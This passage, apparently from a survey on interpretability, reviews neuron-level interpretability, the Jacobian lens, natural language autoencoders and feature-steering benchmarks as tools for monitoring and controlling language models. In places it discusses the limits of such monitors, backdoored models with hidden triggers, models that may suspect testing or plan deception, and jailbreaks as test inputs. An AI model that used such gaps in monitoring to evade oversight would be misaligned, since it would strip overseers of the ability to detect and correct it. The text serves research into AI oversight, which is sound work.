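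In recent models such as Alibaba's Qwen3, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. A positive activation adds a multiple of the neuron's output direction to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole", instead of counting whole neurons. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

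Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes neurons look simpler, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one job each. If the two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81% of neurons. This matters for steering because turning a neuron down past zero activates its other pole.

The 90% figure also depends on the threshold for a weak activation. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to related subjects, such as sea voyages in general and steam engines. Calling it a Titanic neuron describes only its strong activations, and covering all of them would take a broader description. Tools can also make related activations look unrelated. Some of this neuron's activations anticipated the word "boat", which a tool that looked only at earlier text had missed. In the sets that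 Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when strongly active, but these samples were small. Cammarata asks readers to treat any single score as a rough indication.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise because a neuron comes to detect more things step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is less worrying than a random mixture because someone can work out the connection. But a person who saw only the label "do it yourself" would still not expect the neuron to fire on "iy".

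In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. This challenged one of the main reasons for preferring trained features over neurons. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons.

Goodfire's more technical evidence comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass raised the language-modelling loss by 2.9%. The paper also traced what causes each neuron to fire and what later neurons do with its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one whose effects far outweighed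 those of the others.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, and could estimate the neuron's activation on each token. To test these estimates, the researchers removed the neuron and substituted the estimated values, which repaired 73% of the damage that the test could restore. For example, if removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were restorable, the estimates would have repaired about 5.8. The agents also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a poor description.

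A third team, Shone and Dunlap (2026), studied what neurons output instead of what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* interprets neurons' output directions with the J-lens, a tool that relates directions to words. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automatic description of when this neuron fires did not mention John.

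The "John" neuron would be more useful for steering a model than for monitoring it. An operator can expect more "John" in the output after turning the neuron up, but can't tell from seeing it fire whether the conversation concerns the Bible or breaking into an account. The 1% figure is therefore more direct support for steering with neurons than for monitoring with them. A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons steer about as well as trained methods.

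### Weak activations and easy tests

Tigges and colleagues report that neurons are easier to describe when they fire strongly, and that they exert most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. The most readable part is therefore also the part the model relies on most. The 73% figure comes from the high-activation range, so it does not cover weak activations. Removing all the weak activations together raised average loss by 2.9%, which could reflect trivial harm spread over all text or serious harm concentrated in a few rare behaviours. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

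Testing on random text makes the 95% figure easier to reach than it sounds. For example, if a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado, the label "American states" would score nearly as well as "Colorado", because a random passage is unlikely to mention any state. Passages about Utah would be a better test, because they mention a state but would not make the neuron fire.

The figure is also a poor guide to how well the description would work for monitoring. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 1 passage in 1,000, and predictions based on its description are wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires strongly. Among 100,000 passages, a monitor using the description would correctly flag 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires strongly and wrongly flag 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be correct.

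In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong user testingthewaters raises a related objection by asking which prompts and documents Goodfire's results rest on. Interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour that nobody anticipated, so an explanation that works on familiar text still needs to be tested on unfamiliar text. The post suggests harder material, including patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, odd tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. It also proposes that an explanation should predict behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

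This objection doesn't refute the neuron results, and testingthewaters praises the work. But it matters especially to an operator who wants to rule out a behaviour, because a neuron might do one thing on ordinary documents and another on a jailbreak, and an average over ordinary documents would barely reflect the second.

### From readable neurons to a readable model

Even if almost every neuron has a clear description, there may be too many for a person to follow what they do together. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, two per neuron, so the 2 to 4% that nobody understands would number 40,000 to 80,000.

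*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a LessWrong post by inneratom-ai, tests how many neurons must stay on in each of 23 open models for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's experiment. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises with size in the other three families of non-MoE models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Larger models are therefore harder to read in full, even though they need a smaller share of their neurons.

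The post also qualifies Goodfire's result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai includes it, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, compared with 7.8% when only the chosen experts count. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the 18% to 12%. In two other MoE models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai does not assume the same of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

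Ameisen and colleagues found only about a hundred transcoder features active on a token, compared with 286,000 neurons, but the count is probably lower partly because the transcoder leaves out some of the model's computation. The replacement model built with the transcoder chose a different next token from the original model on half of the selected prompts, while the neurons had to keep the loss within 2.9% of the original model's. The two results come from different models and tests, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

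Readable neurons also wouldn't explain attention or remove interference. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress features in the residual stream, where space is scarce, and not in the neurons. If so, Cammarata could be right about the neurons and the connections between them could still be misleading, since neurons in different layers are connected through the residual stream. The "utions" example supports this possibility because both ends of that connection are ordinary tokens, with no trained feature involved.

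Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Being able to read neurons would help an operator trying to control the model find these neurons. But the operator would still have to change enough of them, and could not tell from a description of each neuron whether any were missing. Nanda's concern that many understandable rules could combine into something unexpected also applies here.

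Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of understanding models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change to growing safety needs, including catching reasoning that models no longer write down, and does not say that full explanation is impossible. The team now also studies models at other levels of abstraction, where an answer can be useful without naming every component.

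## How much of a model's state can be put into words

Researchers can also describe a model's activations in words without naming every neuron or feature. Anthropic published two methods for this in 2026. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces a short list of words for an activation, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a few paragraphs about it. The J-lens words account for at most about a tenth of the variance in activations, while 60% or more of the variance can be reconstructed from an NLA's text. Neither figure measures how much of the model an operator can control.

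### The Jacobian lens

Some activations make a model more likely to say a particular word, perhaps many tokens later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built the J-lens to find them. If you change an activation h slightly, the residual stream after the last layer, h_final, also changes, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues average it over many token positions in 1,000 prompts, separately for each layer:

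J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They then apply the model's usual last step to the result:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

W is the matrix the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In effect, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with a single multiplication. It gives a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

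Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 1 in each of two contexts, while a push along another raises it by 1 in one context and lowers it by 1 in the other. The averages are 1 and 0, so the lens detects only the first direction. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Liu, 2026) shows more generally that the lens favours "coherent" directions, along which small changes grow consistently as they pass through the network. A direction could therefore have strong but inconsistent effects on the model's output and still be missing from the list.

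Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, the corresponding row of WJ, called a J-lens vector. An operator can steer the model with this vector or swap it for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

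### How much the J-space holds

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors might match any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such sum, and the remainder is the difference between the two. This decomposition resembles that of an SAE whose dictionary has one entry for each token.

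Gurnee and colleagues arrived at the limit of 25 by adding J-lens vectors one at a time and checking when they stopped improving the reconstruction more than random directions did. In the middle layers, this happened at about 25 vectors for a typical token. Together, these vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model read the word "shark", for example, the lens also listed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired it. The neuroscientists suggest in their contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that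 redundant words may inflate the count.

Experiments with lists support this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those read so far appeared in the lens at a time, and only one or two in any layer. When all 80 words belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. In this case, the lens seems to have picked up the category rather than a memory of the list.

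Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a single concept lies in the J-space. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" some concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to isolate what was distinctive about the activation for that concept. A sum of 16 J-lens vectors, each corresponding to a word, captured a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance in the result.

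### Which part controls the answer

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the small part matters more than the large one. They told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the chosen item for another from the same category, using different parts of the concept vectors. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

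| Directions used for the swap | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The remainder had no effect when the researchers held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values. Its 5% success rate therefore came from effects that later layers wrote back into the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all the edits to the same size, so these percentages compare the directions of the two parts, not their effects at natural size. If a concept vector has length 1 and its J-space part holds 6.5% of the squared length, that part is about 0.25 long and the remainder about 0.97. Making them equal enlarges the J-space part nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that an edit along the J-space part has a far larger effect than an equal edit along the remainder, but it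 does not establish that the J-space part has more influence when nobody intervenes.

The method also partly guarantees this result, because J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that most consistently affect which words the model says. Reasoning is a harder test. Gurnee and colleagues used 90 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, such as working out a country before naming something about it. Swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-lens amounts fixed. So the remainder influenced reasoning considerably, but mostly through the J-space.

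Swapping "France" for "China" might work only because "France" resembles "Paris", so that the edit changes the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths in the model. Swapping the concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept before computing the answer.

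Swaps were less reliable when the researchers applied the same edit to 16 different kinds of question. In this broader test, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was weak in the lens before the swap, so an operator could often tell in advance that a swap was likely to fail.

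### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model still wrote fluently, and its scores barely changed on tasks that involved answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, or finding an answer in a given passage.

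With suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did without it. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens equally often in all these tasks, but only some of the answers depended on it.

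The model's estimate of line length behaved similarly. When the model continued a text with line breaks, it broke lines at about the right width, but no number appeared in the lens and swapping numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

J-space directions cover at most about 10% of the variance, but changing them redirected most of the two-step answers, so a small share of the variance can provide much of the control. Most of the model's processing stays outside the J-space, however, and a clear label does not guarantee control. In the Spanish example, the researchers had found the right concept and could change it at will, but this did not affect the behaviour they might most have wanted to change.

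The behaviour can still be controlled. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues reported that directions from labelled examples can steer a model towards writing in a chosen language. An operator would need to control the writing by a method other than adjusting the J-space, and might not realise this from reading the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict whether a new task will depend on it. They also decline to say that monitoring the J-space would be enough for safety, because a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might become automatic and bypass it.

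### What the lens misses

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears separately as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to realise that they belong together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) works around this by generating candidate phrases, deriving a direction from the text of each phrase, and comparing these directions with the activation.

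The list also has no grammar, so if the lens shows "dog", "man" and "bite", the operator can't tell who bit whom. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the model adds structure that the lens can't detect. To check this, *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) proposes removing the most active J-lens vectors and measuring whether this harms the model's ability to track who did what more than removing random directions does.

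In roughly the first third of the layers, the words are mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or they do and the average Jacobian is too crude to detect it. Even in later layers, some lists of words make no sense.

Nanda, who also contributed to the external commentary, was persuaded that models have a "cognitive space" where they store intermediate results, but described the J-lens as a noisy approximation of it. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others, and thinks these errors matter more for control than for reading. Removing a J-lens vector removes only part of the concept, and using a stronger intervention to compensate also amplifies any error in the vector.

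Nanda's team repeated some of the experiments on Qwen3.6 27B. Tests on concepts shared between languages and on misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and multi-step arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the team had made a mistake. In two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that are closely related in the model.

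The same team found that a model's vocabulary affects what the lens can show. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as one meaning "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens's output when the model processed ambiguous English text, including puns and crossword clues. Steering against them made the model less likely to identify "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a joke. An English-language model may have a similar direction that the lens can't name because no single English token expresses it.

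### From activations to paragraphs

An NLA avoids the single-token limit by describing an activation in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one h came from, produces an estimate ĥ from the explanation alone, without access to h or the text that produced h.

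Training pushes ĥ towards h. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that is higher when the error is smaller:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so both copies need some training before reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and had it guess what a language model would be considering at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to write these guesses from the activations and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the guesses. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this readable style.

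The warm start gives an FVE of around 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 0.61, lower than the NLAs for the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5. The NLA for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 0.38 to 0.71 after a day and a half of training on 16 high-end processors. The training budgets differed, so these figures can't be used to compare the models fairly.

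As training went on, the explanations also became more useful for predicting facts about the input and the model's behaviour. But they are slow to produce because each activation requires generating about 500 tokens, and running an NLA on every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### How often the explanations are true

Most of what an operator would want to learn from an NLA, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested, has no known correct answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the explanations' claims about the input text. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the text's general theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims naming a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about specific details.

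The false claims were usually related to the text. On a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred across several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for repeated themes. This advice is based on claims about the text, and claims about the model's own reasoning could differ in accuracy.

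Explanations of open models did worse under a strict test. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for such models. In all four, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the explanations' claims. A separate model that read only the explanations could still answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, with 79 to 86% accuracy, so the explanations evidently carried useful information.

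It is unclear whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the model.

An initialisation study that Lek and colleagues cite raises a further doubt. In summer 2026, researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the guesses Claude wrote for the warm start. For one, they told Claude to make every statement false. That NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the normal NLA's 0.70, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible given the text. Even for the normal NLA, the share of claims that were plausible fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the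 end of training.

Training did remove material that was merely irrelevant. In another run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess Claude had written, and the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training steps. The sentence took up space without helping the reconstructor. The study used a small, older model and a fifth of Anthropic's training data, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models. But the study is strong evidence that an operator can't use FVE to determine whether an explanation is true.

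### Why false text can give a good reconstruction

An explanation can be false even when the activation can be perfectly reconstructed from it. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) for texts about dogs and (0, 1) for texts about cats. The verbalizer writes "cats" for the dog texts and "dogs" for the cat texts, and the reconstructor learns to turn "cats" into (1, 0) and "dogs" into (0, 1). FVE is then 1, but every explanation is false. Because the two networks learn together, the reward would not correct the mistake. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

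Real NLAs rarely swap concepts so neatly. In a case from Lek and colleagues, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they are names, and parts of them resemble the correct surname, so they could give the reconstructor a good deal of information.

An experiment on Qwen3.6-27B supports this explanation. In that model's NLA, about 90% of the specific names, numbers and quotations were false. But replacing them with others of the same kind reduced FVE by 0.22 on average, while rewriting the general topics and style reduced it by only 0.07. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Both results can hold if each false claim is less useful than a true one but false claims are much more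 common.

A few correct fragments may also account for much of the FVE. Even when Claude was told to write only falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word strongly affects the activation. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each guess, which is about the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67.

The verbalizer's explanations seem to carry information mostly through their meaning, even where their claims are false, rather than through a code hidden in the exact wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, FVE fell only slightly.

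Tests that match explanations to activations have the same weakness as FVE. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. Chalnev's explanations identified the correct activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

### Proposed repairs

The most direct way to reduce false details is to reward true statements. In the Qwen3.6-27B experiment, a modified reward also scored each explanation by the share of its names and numbers that appear in the source text. An explanation that mentions "Jake" and "17" scores 0.5 if only "Jake" is in the text. Over 800 further training steps, the average score rose from 0.12 to 0.42, while FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42. At least for this model, the false details were not necessary for the reconstruction.

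This repair trains the verbalizer to describe the text accurately, but an operator can already read the text. It can't check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested or plans to deceive someone. Lek and colleagues also warn that training on the source text would bias explanations away from what can be extracted from the activation alone.

Their fix, Flow-NLA, changes the reward for reconstruction. The usual reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit an explanation. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). An explanation that rules out the last two halves the possibilities, but the remaining two still average to zero, so the verbalizer gets no reward for it. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the explanation to remove the noise. Ruling out half the candidates makes this easier,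 so it increases the reward.

In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, while false claims and writing defects grew less than under the usual reward. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still reward unsupported statements. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes the more drastic step of training the model under study so that others can verify explanations of its activations. That might help a company that is still developing a model, but not someone examining a finished one.

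### Why 10% and 60% are compatible

The J-space figure and the NLA scores both measure the share of variance that a reconstruction explains, but the reconstructions are very different. The J-space reconstruction can only be a weighted sum of about 25 fixed directions, and its 10% figure excludes the variance that random directions would explain. An NLA can use hundreds of words in any combination, and a large language model turns those words back into an activation.

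That second model, the reconstructor, can supply much that the text never describes, because it starts as a copy of the layers that produced the activation. If the verbalizer just copied out the whole input, the reconstructor could run it through those layers and recover the activation almost exactly. FVE would be close to 1, but the operator would have learned nothing about how the model had interpreted the input. The length limit on explanations prevents the verbalizer from copying long inputs in full, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that explanations sometimes quote the input word for word.

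The Qwen3.6-27B experiment directly measured the overlap between the two methods. About 95% of the improvement in reconstruction during NLA training came from outside the J-space. Reconstruction inside the J-space started out nearly as good as it would get. NLAs therefore seem to score well mainly because their text helps identify the part of the activation that a short list of words leaves out.

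An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that an NLA has put 70% of the model's state into words, and the score is little evidence about control. A more direct test is to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The new rhyme appeared about half the time.

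That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, but this would not account as easily for another experiment. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common than steering with a random direction did. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt.

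People can't use words to edit anything that the verbalizer leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that some information in an activation may be impossible to put into words. A model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it.

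## What happens when features are turned up or down

Swapping words in the J-space changed single answers. An operator would more often want to adjust a general trait, such as bias, across many conversations without making the model worse at other tasks. Since 2024 several groups have measured how well steering does this. Turning features up or down often changes the model's behaviour, but it can have side effects, and simpler methods have tended to do better in direct comparisons.

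### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed up the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with measurements. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, and turned each up and down while Claude 3 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions measured bias or political opinions. The researchers also used questions from MMLU and PubMedQA, standard tests of general and medical knowledge, to check whether steering had damaged the model.

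The steering factor ranged from −20 to 20. The model kept most of its accuracy on the knowledge questions when the factor was between −5 and 5. Outside that range, accuracy dropped sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. The researchers were surprised that the usable range was the same for all 29 features. Perhaps the damage depends mostly on how far an activation moves and little on which feature moves it.

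Inside the range, some features did what their labels suggested. Turning up a feature for left-wing political ideologies, for example, reduced the share of anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero. Other effects were harder to predict. Turning up a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias made the model's answers more biased, raising the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The label identifies the topic on which the feature fires, but researchers can't tell from it whether turning the feature up will increase or reduce bias.

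Labels were also a poor guide to which feature would have the most influence. An anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%.

The two most useful features were general ones, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives. Turning up either tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of the test. Setting the multiple-perspectives feature to a factor of 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias questions. Adjusting one feature can therefore improve several related traits at once, as long as the operator wants them all to move in the same direction.

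The study's results are noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers to each question. They also steered the model while it read the question, so some of the effects may come from the model understanding the question differently. In a small preliminary test, prompts had side effects comparable to those of steering, so such side effects may not be specific to features.

### AxBench

Anthropic had hardly compared steering with other ways of changing a model's behaviour. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a benchmark for doing so, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and a steering method has to make it work in a particular concept, such as baseball. A second language model then gives the response 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: whether it includes the concept,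 whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method gains nothing by making the model repeat "baseball" endlessly. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and calculated the score on the other half. These are the results for the larger model at two of its layers:

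| Method | What it does | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single direction on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
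| SAE feature | Turns up the feature labelled with the concept | 0.191 | 0.140 |

At layer 20, SAE features scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. Using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected the concept did not help, with scores of 0.186 and 0.143. Wu and colleagues also found that being better at detecting a concept did not make a method better at steering towards it.

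Prompting's lead over adjusting features matters less for control than it appears to. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that developers trained the model to respond to prompts, so the comparison can seem unfair. The comparison also helps little when an operator worries that the model might not follow instructions, which is when adjusting features directly would be most valuable.

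LoReFT changes activations, as SAE steering does, but it learns the edit through training, and nobody has to understand it. It scored about four times as high as SAE features at layer 20 and more than five times as high at layer 31. The low scores of SAE features therefore come at least partly from the choice of edit, and they are not the limit of what people can achieve by changing activations.

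### An easier test with similar results

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions on four small open models. They deliberately made the test easy, using ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and snow, and 210 prompts open-ended enough to fit almost any topic. They measured how often the topic appeared in the output and whether the text stayed coherent.

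One of the methods was the logit lens, a simpler relative of the J-lens that applies the model's final word-scoring step to an activation from an earlier layer. Bhalla and colleagues steered with it by raising the score of one word and then converting the scores back into an activation. An operator can use this method to adjust any token in the vocabulary without relying on feature labels, which may be wrong. The logit lens and a trained variant of it outperformed SAE features and linear probes. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that many SAE features had incorrect labels and that the probes had learned accidental correlations. All the methods often made the text less coherent, and prompting worked better than any of them.

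Part of the loss of coherence with SAEs may come from how the researchers inserted the edit. They replaced each activation with the edited reconstruction, so the model also lost whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding this reconstruction error back, as Templeton and colleagues did in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, because otherwise the test measures the effects of a poor reconstruction along with those of the feature. Unread computation limits steering if the operator discards it, but the operator can keep it without being able to read it.

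### Choosing features by what they do

Most researchers had chosen features by looking at the text that activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this often selects the wrong ones, because a feature that detects a concept in the input may do little to put it in the output. They define two scores to distinguish these roles, both starting from the 20 tokens that the logit lens associates most strongly with the feature's direction.

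The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which are also found in that list of 20. If a feature fires most on "primary" and its list consists of variants of "primary", the input score is high.

The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turned the feature up strongly. They then found the listed token that the model ranked highest as the next word, and calculated

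P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature turned up minus P without it. For a token near the top of a large vocabulary, r/V is almost zero, so the output score is roughly the probability that the feature has given to one of its own words.

Two features in Gemma 2 2B illustrate the difference between a high input score and a high output score. The "primary" feature, in an early layer, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up to medium strength had no useful effect, and at high strength the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A "hair" feature in a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was turned up moderately, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

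Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma models. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and almost no output score, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Few features scored highly on both. Requiring an output score of only 0.01 eliminated about 60% of the features. An operator who assumed that every labelled feature could be used to steer the model would therefore greatly overestimate how many can.

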